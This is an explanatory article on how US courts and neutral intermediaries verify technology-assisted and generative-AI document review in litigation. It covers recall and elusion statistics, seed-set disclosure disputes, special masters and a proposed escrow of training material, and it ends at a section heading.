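# Neutral intermediaries for verifying AI-assisted work between parties who distrust each other

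## What a neutral checks when one side will not show its AI process

A neutral is a person or body that belongs to neither side of a dispute, sees more of one side's material than the other side may see, and reports a conclusion. Neutrals have long existed, but they now also check AI processes that companies and governments rely on and will not open to an adversary, such as a model that sorts evidence for a lawsuit or a training run inside a laboratory. The adversary wants proof that the process did what its owner claims. Much of the practical experience comes from American courts, where one side has a legal duty to give evidence to the other and often has a strong incentive to withhold some of it.

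Suppose a maker of insulin pumps sues a rival, alleging that the rival advertised its pump as reliable while knowing that it failed. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence, the claimant asks for every document about the pump's failures. The rival has a million emails and files. Its lawyers use a model to sort them, hand over 40,000 and say the rest are irrelevant. The claimant finds almost nothing in the 40,000 from the engineering team in the months before launch, and suspects that the model missed relevant documents or that somebody steered it away from them. Here the rival is the inspected party, the side whose AI process is in question, and the claimant is the checking party.

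The claimant could ask to read the other 960,000 documents. These include design files for the next pump, which a competitor would want to see, and complaints from patients who never agreed to share their medical details with a stranger's lawyers. The claimant could instead ask for only the documents that the lawyers used to train the model, but the choice of examples and the label on each one would show what the lawyers think the case is about. US law protects such "work product", which Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. House of Representatives print, December 2024) defines as material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. Judges have differed over how much of it an opponent may demand. A court can order that disclosure in the case waives no protection, there or in any other federal or state proceeding, but the competitor's lawyers will still have read the documents.

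A bare promise also fails, because the lawyer who makes it may be lying or mistaken. If she has read 60,000 documents, she has no direct knowledge of the 940,000 she did not read. She may sincerely believe the review was thorough and be wrong, and the claimant cannot tell her sincere assurance from a dishonest one.

### How a model sorts a million documents

Lawyers call this kind of sorting technology-assisted review, or TAR. It persists because of cost. Document review is still the most expensive part of discovery, according to *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. In the common version, lawyers who know the case read a first batch of perhaps 2,000 documents, called the seed set, and code each one as relevant or not relevant. A learning algorithm fits a model to those decisions, in effect finding which words, senders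 and phrases go with a "relevant" code. The model then scores every unread document. The lawyers code more documents, often those with the highest scores or the least certain predictions, and the algorithm refits the model. When further rounds change little, the team picks a cut-off score. People read the documents above it, and the review sets aside the rest, called the null set, as not relevant.

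A mistake in the seed set can affect many documents. If the lawyers read the request narrowly and code the engineers' bench-test reports as irrelevant, the model will treat every similar report among the million documents as irrelevant too. Some teams now use generative AI to review the documents, with written instructions in place of a seed set. The opponent then wants to see the instructions, but the arithmetic for judging the result is the same.

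Say that 50,000 of the million documents are in truth relevant, and that the pump maker's review came out like this:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by the model | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Null set | 10,000 | 930,000 | 940,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, here 40,000 of 50,000, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of marked documents that are relevant, here 40,000 of 60,000, or 67 percent. Low precision mostly hurts the party paying people to read the marked documents. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant, here 10,000 of 940,000, or about 1.1 percent.

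The elusion rate is the easiest of these figures to misuse, because a low rate sounds reassuring but a checking party learns very little from it alone. In this case, only 1 percent of the documents set aside were relevant, yet they made up a fifth of all the relevant evidence. If the collection had held 12,500 relevant documents, and the review had marked 5,000 documents and caught 2,500 of the relevant ones, the elusion rate would still be about 1 percent, but recall would be 20 percent.

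Nobody in a real dispute knows the true totals. The usual way to estimate them is to draw documents at random from the null set and read them. If a reader finds 25 relevant documents in a sample of 2,400, the estimate is that about 9,800 relevant documents remain in the null set. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 6,000 to 14,000, which puts recall somewhere between 73 and 86 percent. A neutral is practical because one person can read 2,400 documents in a week or two and so test the sorting of a million, and the claimant need not read any. The protocol in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation is a well-known example of a negotiated test of this general kind.

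The sample is only as reliable as the judgement of the person who reads it. If the lawyers who coded the seed set read the request too narrowly and also code the sample, they will repeat the error and the sample will not reveal it. A neutral can avoid this by reading the sample herself, or by giving it to someone who does not know how the model scored each document.

The other fault is an incomplete collection. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes review for production as identifying, within a specific collection, the documents that meet criteria typically set by an adversary. Every figure above is relative to that collection. If the engineers also discussed failures in a chat system that nobody copied into the million documents, and that system holds 30,000 more relevant messages, then the review has found 40,000 of 80,000 relevant documents.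 Real recall is 50 percent, but samples drawn from the million will still give an estimate of about 80 percent. Completeness, the assurance that nothing relevant was missing from what the neutral saw, is therefore separate from whether the review sorted that material correctly.

### Two ways for a US judge to bring in a neutral

According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, a court's power to appoint neutral experts comes from Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and from the court's inherent power to do what its decisions require. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure separately authorizes courts to appoint masters, who are something like deputy judges with a narrow assignment. An expert appointed under Rule 706 is a witness who belongs to neither party.

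The deputy's older title is special master, though the American Bar Association now uses "court-appointed neutral" in its guidelines. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may appoint one to perform duties to which the parties consent, or to handle matters before or after trial that no available judge in the district can deal with effectively and promptly. The committee that rewrote the rule in 2003 thought a pretrial master appropriate only when the need is clear. In a note for New York University's intellectual property journal, Chang argues that judges should readily appoint technically expert masters in copyright class actions against AI developers, because the systems are opaque and the data enormous. She would limit this to cases that reach discovery. Her examples of what to settle early include whether a developer trained a particular model only on public-domain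 works. A neutral could answer that without publishing the dataset.

The parties may propose candidates for master, and the judge chooses. The candidate must first swear an affidavit disclosing any tie that would disqualify a judge, and the parties can waive a conflict only with the court's approval. One or more of the parties pay the fee, or it comes from money under the court's control. The judge divides the fee after considering the amount at stake, each side's means, and which side did more to make a master necessary, and may revise an interim split after deciding the merits. The Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals notes that sovereign immunity can stop a court from charging a government party its share.

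A neutral who tests a null set must handle the inspected party's documents out of the checking party's sight, and courts ordinarily distrust such one-sided contact. Under Rule 53, the order appointing a master must state when, if ever, the master may speak privately with the court or a party. In notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code, the advisory committee advises against private contact with parties in most settings. It adds that such contact may be useful when a master inspects documents to settle a claim of privilege, which is close to what a null-set test involves.

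The master files a report and serves it on both sides unless the court orders otherwise, and they have 21 days to object. The judge decides objections on facts and on law afresh. With the judge's approval, the parties can agree to a more lenient review of the facts or, if the master was appointed by consent or for pretrial work, agree that the factual findings are final. They cannot do either for conclusions of law. The judge may overturn procedural rulings only for abuse of discretion, unless the appointing order sets another standard. A finding that recall was about 80 percent is therefore open to fresh review, but a ruling that the pump maker must draw a second sample is probably procedural and so harder to overturn.

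Rule 706 differs on nearly every point. A judge may appoint an expert on a party's motion or on the judge's own initiative, and may choose someone the parties did not nominate, but the expert must agree to serve. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert in the proportion the judge sets, and the fee then counts as a cost of the case, which the loser commonly bears. The rule has no provision on private contact, but it requires the expert to tell the parties of any findings. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine at trial. The findings are evidence for the judge or jury to weigh, with no separate review.

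Cross-examination can reach the facts behind an expert's opinion, which is awkward when the AI process is secret. A Rule 706 expert who has read the pump maker's null set may have to discuss it in front of the people the company was keeping it from, unless the judge limits the questioning. A master's working record is easier to seal, but a jury can hear directly from the expert. The 2003 committee foresaw that a judge might give one person both jobs, but it did not resolve the difficulties this would create.

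Judges seldom appoint experts under Rule 706. The Federal Judicial Center has published a study of why, and the rule's drafters already knew that appointments were infrequent. In their notes, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 706* (2012), they record the objection that a court's expert acquires an "aura of infallibility". They also argue that, even if appointments are rare, the mere possibility of a neutral expert has a "sobering effect" on the parties' experts. The same may hold for document review, where a company that expects a neutral to sample its null set has a reason to sample it first.

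### Deposits, locked rooms and fingerprints

In an escrow, the inspected party deposits material with a neutral, who releases or examines it only if an agreed condition is met. The pump maker might deposit its seed set and agree that the neutral will open it only if a sample of the null set contains too many relevant documents. The seed set otherwise stays confidential, and the company cannot alter the deposited copy after a complaint arrives.

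A secure inspection room lets the checking party's own experts examine the material without taking it away. They typically work under supervision on a computer with no network connection, with limits on notes and printouts. They can pursue suspicions that a neutral might not share, but they leave with whatever they remember.

A hash commitment uses mathematics instead of a custodian to show that files have not changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string. The pump maker could publish the string for its million documents on the day it collects them. If it later shows the collection to a neutral, she recomputes the string, and a match means that nobody has altered, added or removed anything since that day. The string reveals practically nothing about the contents. But a match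 would not show that the chat system is missing, because the string for an incomplete collection still matches that collection.

### Four questions for every case

These arrangements work so differently that they are hard to compare without a common set of questions. Four questions apply to both a document review and a warhead inspection: who chose the neutral and pays them, what the neutral saw, what information left the room, and how anyone knows that the material was complete.

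In court, a judge largely settles who chooses the reviewer and who pays. Outside court, the inspected party often does the hiring, and a reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to please it. Rule 706's drafters had this in mind when they complained of parties shopping for experts.

The neutral may see anything from the inspected party's own summary to a random sample that the neutral drew. A confident report based on a summary is weaker evidence than a hesitant one based on the sample. The neutral may then release a single yes or no, a recall figure with its margin of error, or a long report from which the inspected party had the right to strike passages. A more detailed release lets the checking party test the conclusion, but it also reveals more of what the secrecy was meant to protect.

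Completeness is usually the hardest to establish, because the party that left a gap also holds the evidence of it. A master who holds a hearing can use the court's power to compel testimony about where the engineers kept their chats, and can sanction a company that hid them. A neutral working under a private contract has only the access that the contract grants.

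## Disclosure disputes over AI document review, and the escrowed seed set

Since 2012 American judges have disagreed over whether a party that sorts its documents with a model must show its opponent how it trained the model. In 2017 the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, called disclosure of seed sets "one of the most contentious issues" in technology-assisted review (quoted in Weiner and Backhouse 2019). The party using the model wants to protect its work product, while its opponent fears missing evidence it needs because the model was trained on bad examples.

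### Seed sets on offer, and one refusal

The first court opinion to approve TAR was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group* (2012), in a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL. Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge who handled pretrial disputes for the district judge, wrote the opinion. The collection held about three million emails, and the two sides agreed to use a model but disagreed on how. MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 documents that the model ranked highest, at about $5 each. Peck declined to set a cutoff before anyone knew how many relevant documents ranked below it.

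For the seed set, MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs a random sample of 2,399 emails with the code its lawyers had given each one, the examples the lawyers had picked by judgement or keyword search, and some 4,000 documents they had coded after running the plaintiffs' own keywords. The plaintiffs would also see every document from seven more rounds of training, at least 500 a round, and a final random sample of 2,399 from the emails the model had rejected. MSL would withhold only privileged documents.

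Peck later described this openness as voluntary, but two months before the last hearing he had told MSL's lawyers that if they used predictive coding, an older name for TAR, they would have to hand over the seed set, including the irrelevant documents. *Safeguarding the Seed Set* (Facciola and Favro, 2015) records that the plaintiffs still objected to the whole protocol, and that the parties went on to litigate the relevance of individual documents.

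Other judges also supported sharing the seed set. In July 2012 a New York judge let JPMorgan use TAR over a federal housing agency's objection, on condition that the agency got full access to the seed set except for privileged material. In a 2014 case between Bridgestone and IBM, the judge let Bridgestone switch to TAR partway through its review and expected it to keep its promise to share the seed documents. The parties in litigation over the diabetes drug Actos went further and had experts from both sides code the seed set together.

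Biomet, a maker of hip implants, refused to identify the documents in its seed set, and in August 2013 a judge declined to make it do so. The patients suing Biomet already had the relevant documents from the set, mixed in with everything else it had produced, and wanted to know which they were so that they could suggest better search terms. According to eDiscovery Law's *Court Declines to Compel Identification of Seed Set, Encourages Cooperation*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, the judge saw this as a question about how Biomet had used certain documents before disclosing them. The federal rule on the scope of discovery covers information that bears on a claim or defence, and he found that it gave him no power to make Biomet answer. He thought a demand for the whole seed set, including the irrelevant examples, would go even further beyond the rule.

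The judge was still uneasy because Biomet had not explained how answering would harm it. He warned that an unexplained refusal can make a court wonder what a party is hiding, and he urged the company to reconsider. The warning carried some weight because a judge has discretion over many later rulings in a case, but the patients did not get an answer.

### Continuous active learning

In March 2015 Peck ruled in another TAR case, *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, between two mining companies. He wrote that courts were split on whether a party had to disclose its seed set without an agreement between the parties. He did not have to decide the question, because Rio Tinto and Vale had agreed to disclose the non-privileged documents in their control sets. A control set is a random sample that lawyers code and keep out of the training so they can test the model on it. He added that the seed set matters much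 less when the review uses continuous active learning.

The reason is that the two methods stop training at different points. In the older method, lawyers code a seed set and perhaps a few more batches, then freeze the model and let it rank everything, so the seed set's errors stay in the ranking. In continuous active learning, the software ranks the collection, sends the top unread documents to the reviewers, learns from their codes, and repeats this until the batches contain few relevant documents. Skadden's *Long Live Predictive Coding* (2018), a law firm's guide, notes that such tools generally need no seed set. If the insulin-pump maker began with 500 seed documents and its reviewers then coded 60,000 more, the seeds would make up less than 1 percent of what the model had learned from. A poor seed set could waste the first few batches, but the later codes would outweigh it.

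Later coding decisions would outweigh errors in the seed set only if they were better. If the same team reads the request too narrowly throughout the review, continuous learning trains the model on 60,000 decisions based on the same misreading. A type of relevant document that looks like nothing the reviewers have seen may also never rank high enough for anyone to read it. Continuous learning therefore moves the question from the seed set to all the coding decisions, which is much more to ask an opponent to disclose.

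Peck quoted Grossman and Cormack's view that disclosing a seed set gives the checking party "false comfort". (He later appointed Grossman special master in the same case.) He thought a checking party could instead protect itself by estimating recall when the review ends, looking for gaps in what it received, and reading samples of the documents the review rejected. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reading, because parties would then avoid it. His three alternatives are sensible, but two of them need the inspected party's cooperation or a court order, just as disclosing the seed set does.

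### A judge reads the training notes herself

New York City reserved half the apartments in some affordable-housing lotteries for people who already lived in the district. Three African-American residents sued, arguing that the policy discriminated and kept the city segregated. The City had to search the files of 50 officials and began by having people read everything. After the plaintiffs complained about the pace, Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker told it to use technology-assisted review (TAR).

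The plaintiffs then argued that the City's reviewers had mistrained the model by marking too many documents as irrelevant. They could read five documents that the City had withheld as irrelevant, because a production error had left the text visible, and the text looked relevant. The City conceded that two of the five were arguably relevant. Both came from the human review, and the City had used them in the first round of training.

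In *Winfield v. City of New York*, Parker (2017) ordered the City to describe its training process to her privately, which it did in two letters, and she did not send the seed set to the plaintiffs. She learned that the seed set held more than 7,200 documents, including some that the City drew at random and ready-made examples such as the pleadings and the plaintiffs' own requests. Five full rounds of training followed, and then a validation test. She also read 15 documents that the City had first withheld as privileged and then relabelled as irrelevant, and found nearly all of them relevant to some degree. In her view, 20 wrong labels in 100,000 reviewed documents did not discredit the model. She held that a court should not open up a party's review process without good cause, such as gross negligence or the absence of specific documents that probably exist.

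But Parker thought the errors, and the low share of relevant documents the software was finding, justified letting the plaintiffs check some of the results. The City had to give them 300 documents, chosen at random from the non-privileged ones it had marked irrelevant in the files of the housing department and the Mayor's Office, and another 100 from the planning department and the homeless services chief. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could see them. She refused to disclose the City's cut-off score and held that the two letters were work product.

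Parker was in effect acting as the neutral, since she saw more than the plaintiffs did and reported a conclusion. But she saw mainly the City's own account of the training, not the 7,200 coded documents, so her finding that the City trained the model properly is only as reliable as that account. The sample was the stronger check. If the plaintiffs read 300 random documents and find none relevant, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the pool is relevant. A sample of that size can detect a review that was much too narrow, but it is less likely to detect one that was only slightly too narrow.

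### The work-product argument and a judge's answer

The City had called its training notes core work product, and Parker agreed. Facciola, a retired magistrate judge, and Favro, who worked for the e-discovery company Recommind, had argued for extending that protection to the seed set. They start from *Hickman v. Taylor*, the 1947 Supreme Court decision that gave lawyers a zone of privacy for preparing a case. The federal rules built two levels of protection on it. An opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing substantial need and undue hardship, but can almost never obtain opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's mental impressions or theories.

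In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), a lawyer had picked a few documents out of thousands to prepare a witness. The other side already had all the documents and wanted to know which ones he had picked. A federal appeals court held that his selection was opinion work product because it could reveal what he thought important. Facciola and Favro argue that a lawyer who picks seed documents makes the same kind of choice, selecting a few documents from a very large pile without intending the other side to see the selection.

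They accept several limits. If software draws the seed set at random, no lawyer has selected anything, though a lawyer's coding of the documents might still deserve protection. A party claiming protection must show a real risk of exposing its lawyers' thinking. The protection covers which documents the lawyer chose, and a party cannot use it to withhold a relevant document. A very large selection may reveal too little about the lawyer's strategy to qualify. They also accept that a court might order disclosure when there are reasonable questions about the quality of a production. They conceded in 2015 that no court had yet applied the doctrine to a seed set.

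Uber made a version of this argument in 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission was suing it. It had produced about 18,000 documents from its employees' files and described that as a quarter of the total. The FTC thought the implied total of 72,000 was far too low. Uber answered that its estimate left out Slack messages and that the likely total was 156,000. Only about 10 percent of the documents under review were being marked relevant, which Uber attributed to broad search terms and the FTC to narrow coding.

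eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reproduces much of Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson's reasoning in his July 2 ruling. Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent because the production deadline was eleven days away. But he ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that reviewers had marked irrelevant in its initial seed set. Uber would have preferred to sample the model's output. Hixson chose the seed set partly because Uber could produce that sample before the deadline, and partly because the relevance rate had hardly changed, which suggested that the reviewers had coded consistently from the start. If the sample showed bad training, he could order Uber to retrain the model.

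He dismissed the work-product claim in a few lines, writing that it "doesn't make any sense." He reasoned that if marking a document irrelevant reveals the lawyers' thinking, so does marking one relevant, and a party could refuse to produce anything.

That answers Uber well, but it is a weaker answer to Facciola and Favro, who worry less about the codes than about which documents the lawyer picked as examples. The rules make a party reveal which documents are relevant to a request, because it must produce them, but not which few it considers typical. Hixson's order largely avoids the problem because the 300 were picked at random, not by Uber's lawyers. The FTC learns how the reviewers applied the request but very little about which examples they thought worth choosing. The order also fits the exception Facciola and Favro allowed for reasonable doubts about a production.

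Hixson relied on *Winfield* but read slightly too much into it, taking it to have ordered a sample of training documents. The samples Parker ordered came from everything the City had marked irrelevant, and she had protected the City's description of its training. That pool overlapped with the training documents, because the City had trained its model partly on documents that people had already read and coded, but she never ordered the City to sample its seed set.

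### When generative AI does the reading

Two days before the Uber ruling, another magistrate judge in the same California district had signed an order reaching the opposite result. Subscribers to LinkedIn's premium service accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees and gave the matching documents to Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, which decided whether each one was relevant. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn told them that it had used no seed set, that the tool was making the final decisions, and that people were checking samples of each kind of decision.

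The plaintiffs wanted more, including an estimate of the elusion rate, the error rate and the number of human checkers, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes her two grounds. First, the parties' discovery order required LinkedIn only to say whether it would use TAR, and it had done so. Second, the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the production, which a court normally requires before it allows discovery about discovery. They had pointed to the number of documents, 204,444, which she held was not enough on its own.

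Two law firms welcomed the ruling in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. Arnold & Porter called it the right result, and Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, wrote that it offers reassurance to lawyers who had held back from using these tools. The ruling is defensible because if a court let every opponent audit every review on a hunch, the audits could cost more than the review saved. But the rule is circular, since the plaintiffs must show a specific deficiency to see the figures most likely to reveal one. The plaintiffs in *Winfield* got past that barrier because the City made a mistake with its redactions, and most litigants will not have such a mistake to point to.

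Beeler also let LinkedIn filter the documents with search terms before the AI reviewed them. She had reason to, since the plaintiffs had never argued that the 25 strings were too narrow, and the files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days. For anyone checking such a review, this filtering matters more than the AI, because a document that matches no string never reaches the model and so isn't counted in any elusion rate.

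The two California rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, point out that the LinkedIn parties had negotiated an order on what to disclose, and they expect courts to reach differing results where no such agreement exists. The FTC had also raised a concrete dispute about the 10 percent relevance rate that only data could settle. Neither order binds another judge, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes of the LinkedIn order.

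### A protocol that discloses the prompts, and a ceiling that can mislead

A third approach came a week later in the same district. In *James v. Cerebras Systems* the parties agreed on a detailed protocol, and a magistrate judge entered it as an order on July 7. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), a commentary republished by an association of e-discovery specialists, calls it the first agreement its author had seen that treats generative AI as its own category of document review.

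Each side must name the AI model it uses, its version and where it runs. It must disclose how it narrowed the set of documents beforehand and which file types the AI skipped. It must also hand over every prompt, and if it changes one, it must send the other side a marked-up version within three business days. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* found the prompt disclosure surprising, since many lawyers would consider prompts work product. Berman and colleagues advise their clients to treat them that way. The prompt log is the closest thing a generative review has to a seed set, and here two litigants agreed to exchange it.

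The protocol also covers results. People read a random sample of the documents that the AI rejected, large enough for 95 percent confidence with a margin of 2 points, and the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3 percent. It is a much firmer commitment than LinkedIn's. But a low elusion rate, as the pump example showed, can go with low recall. Take a null set of 900,000 documents with an elusion rate of exactly 3 percent, so that 27,000 relevant documents stay hidden:

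| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall | Elusion rate needed for 75 percent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 27,000 | 85 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 60,000 | 27,000 | 69 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 10,000 | 27,000 | 27 percent | 0.4 percent |

All three reviews meet the ceiling, although the last one missed nearly three quarters of the evidence. In a collection where fewer than 3 documents in 100 are relevant, a party could hand over nothing and still pass.

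Sampling error adds a little more uncertainty to the figures. A margin of 2 points requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, which is where the 2,399 in *Da Silva Moore* came from. If 3 percent of such a sample is relevant, the true rate is probably between 2.3 and 3.7 percent, and recall in the middle row could be anywhere from 64 to 74 percent. The checking party can calculate recall from elusion if it also knows the size of the null set and the number of relevant documents found. If the protocol states a recall target, as Uber's did, the checking party doesn't need to do this calculation.

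### An expert who used a chatbot

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert on the history of climate science is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. She and a research assistant used a generative AI tool to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants had produced. Shell asked for the prompts they had used.

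On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to produce the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) sets out the three arguments he rejected. The foundation first argued that prompts are not discoverable. Farrish held that an expert's methods are, and that the way Oreskes narrowed the documents was part of her method. The foundation also cited an agreement between the parties that protected experts' notes, but he would not read "notes" to include prompts without clearer wording. Finally, it said that there were no prompts, only search terms, which it had already handed over. Courts normally accept such a statement if it is made in good faith, but the research assistant had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration, and Farrish thought this gave Shell an evidence-based reason to doubt the foundation's statement.

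The foundation objected on June 2, arguing among other things that the magistrate judge had used the broad test for general discovery instead of the narrower rule for experts, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). The next day the district judge, Vernon Oliver, stayed the order until he could rule on the objection. On November 20 he upheld the order in a 13-page decision. The Donovan–Shell Archive, a website devoted to Shell's conduct, drafted its account of that decision, *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), with help from ChatGPT, so the details deserve some caution.

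The ruling does not cover the lawyers who run a document review. An expert has to defend in court how she formed her opinions, but a lawyer's prompts probably count as opinion work product, according to Arnold & Porter's reading of the cases so far. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the foundation sought the stay by arguing that the order demanded material that does not exist. If nobody saved the prompts, an order to disclose them will produce nothing, so someone has to save the record during the review and keep it out of the parties' reach.

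### Putting the seed set in escrow

An escrow would do that, and it would also be a compromise between giving the seed set to an opponent and leaving it with the party that made it. No reported order appears to have put a seed set in escrow, so the idea is still a proposal. The closest parallel is Parker's private reading of the City's letters. An escrow could work as follows for the insulin pump maker, whose review marked 60,000 of a million documents, found 40,000 relevant ones and left 940,000 in the null set.

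When its lawyers finish coding the seed set, the company gives a copy to a neutral. The copy includes the documents, the code on each, who assigned it and when, the written instructions to the coders, and the software's version and settings. If the company uses continuous active learning, it adds the later batches as reviewers finish them, since the software learns mostly from those. A team that uses generative AI would deposit every version of its prompts.

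On the same day, the company computes one hash of the whole package and sends it to the claimant. It should not publish a separate hash for each document, because the claimant could then hash the documents it has already received, look for matches, and learn which ones were in the seed set. Biomet refused to tell its opponents this. The single hash would expose a later change to any label, but it cannot stop the company from losing the package or refusing to open it, so somebody else has to hold a copy.

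The parties also write down in advance what will open the deposit. Suppose they choose estimated recall below 75 percent. The company found 40,000 relevant documents, so recall is below 75 percent if it missed more than about 13,300, or 1.4 percent of the null set. The neutral reads 2,400 documents at random from the null set and opens the deposit if 35 or more are relevant. If the review actually reached 80 percent recall, sampling error will open the deposit about 4 percent of the time. If it reached only 70 percent, the deposit will stay shut about 7 or 8 percent of the time. The parties can change those odds by moving the threshold or reading a bigger sample. They could also add a second trigger, such as a relevant document that the company marked irrelevant but that turns up from another source.

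If the deposit is opened, the neutral recomputes the hash and compares it with the one the claimant has held since the start. She then codes a random sample of the seed documents without looking at the lawyers' codes, and reports how often and on what subjects she disagrees with them. The claimant does not need to see the seed set. If the judge thinks the claimant should see the disputed documents, the judge can limit access to lawyers and experts, as Parker did, and order that the disclosure waives no protection. If the conditions for opening the deposit are never met, the neutral destroys the package when the case ends.

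The arrangement meets several objections from both sides. Facciola and Favro accept that doubts about quality can justify disclosure, and a failed recall test is a stronger reason for doubt than most. It would also count as the specific deficiency that Beeler looked for in *Schulte*. But she refused the plaintiffs the estimate that would have served as a trigger. An escrow therefore does little good unless the parties agree on the test at the start of the case, as the Cerebras litigants did, or a judge orders one.

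Opening the deposit would show what labels the company had on record at the date of the hash, and that nobody changed them after the complaint arrived. It would also show whether the coders had read the request narrowly, and whether they had coded the engineers' bench-test reports as irrelevant from the first day. It would not show why, because a lawyer who misunderstood the request and a lawyer who wanted to hide the reports can leave identical labels.

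Bad labels would not prove that the seed set caused the low recall. The company might have set its cut-off score too high, or the software might have failed to read scanned pages. Under continuous active learning, later coding decisions could also matter far more than the first ones. Even if the labels were good, the company could still be at fault, since it might never have collected messages from the engineers' chat system.

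A dishonest company could also deposit a careful seed set and train its model on a different one, and the hash would still match. To catch this, the neutral would have to retrain the model from the deposited examples and settings, run it over the same million documents and check whether the scores are the same. She could probably do this with conventional TAR software that fixes its random choices. A generative model hosted by a vendor would be harder to check, because the vendor may have replaced the version by the time anyone opens the escrow, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different days.

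## Special masters who test an AI document review: Broiler Chicken and Walgreen

An escrow of this kind depends on a neutral who can test a review and judge the result. American judges have often given that job to Maura Grossman, a lawyer and research professor at the University of Waterloo. She and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack produced some of the best-known research on TAR. She has served as special master in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the Broiler Chicken litigation and a suit against the pharmacy chain Walgreens.

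### An appointment that one side opposed

From January 2015 Peck repeatedly suggested that the two mining companies in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* agree on Grossman as special master. Vale asked for her at the end of June. Rio Tinto accepted that she was eminently qualified but objected that Vale had agreed too late and that the companies would now reargue settled questions. It also pointed out that one of Vale's lawyers had talked to her three times about TAR.

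Peck appointed her in July and explained why in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015). One of the conversations was connected with the Sedona Conference, and he did not want to discourage lawyers from joining such groups. In the other two, the lawyer had asked her where to find information, and nothing they discussed would come before her as special master. Peck thought the lawyer might have been wiser not to ask, since the court had already proposed her for the job, but he saw nothing wrong in her answering. He added that her published views on one disputed issue, filtering documents by keyword before using TAR, went against Vale.

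His answer is reasonable, but the problem will recur, because few people know this subject well and most of them know each other. Peck had appeared on panels with Grossman. Six years later she was the plaintiffs' expert in an antitrust case against chemical makers, arguing for a test much like the one she had helped set up as a neutral. A special master's affidavit would disclose a financial tie to a party, but it is not designed to reveal strong opinions about how lawyers ought to search. Peck dealt with that by requiring Grossman to ask whether the companies' work was reasonable and proportionate, not whether it matched the practices she might use in her own firm.

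Vale wanted whichever side raised an issue to pay for the special master's time on it. Peck refused, because he had already told the companies that a side agreeing to a special master must also agree to pay, and that the court could reallocate the cost later. He set the special master's rate at $850 an hour. Vale's rule would have discouraged a side that suspected a problem from raising it. But under Peck's rule, the first side to agree takes on the bill, so each side has a reason to wait.

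The order let Grossman speak privately with Peck about anything, but she could speak privately with a party only about scheduling unless every side consented. She therefore could not privately review one company's rejected documents without the other company's permission. The companies had 10 days to object to her rulings, about half the time Rule 53 normally allows.

### What the Broiler Chicken order makes each side disclose

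Broilers are chickens raised for meat. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, buyers are suing the main American producers, in a market the buyers say is worth more than $30 billion a year. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's order of January 3, 2018, which Grossman also signed as special master, governs how every party searches its files (Gilbert, 2018). Its aim is reasonable openness about which documents a party searches, without micromanaging the party or exposing its lawyers' work product.

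A party that uses TAR must name the software and the vendor, and describe in general terms how it will train the model, which sources it will include or leave out, and what quality checks it will run. The opponent then has seven days to raise concerns, and it may suggest example documents for the training. The party using TAR can reject the suggestions, and if the two sides cannot agree, Grossman decides. The parties promised to follow her direction unless they could show good cause not to, and they kept the right to go to the judge.

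The order does not require anyone to hand over a seed set or the codes on training documents, but it does require some disclosure about the process. At the end of discovery, a party must list the files it did not manage to process, such as encrypted files it could not open. If it removes documents in ways the order does not already allow, it must disclose how. The opponent could also name a limited number of people whose email it wanted the model to rank without a keyword filter first. That option matters because the later test has a gap.

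A party that searches by keyword must disclose more. It has to give its search terms, the software's version and details such as whether the tool is case-sensitive, and then negotiate over the terms. The test at the end of the review applies to both kinds of party, including one whose lawyers read everything themselves. This partly answers Peck's worry that courts would hold TAR to a higher standard than human reading.

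### Three thousand documents, read blind

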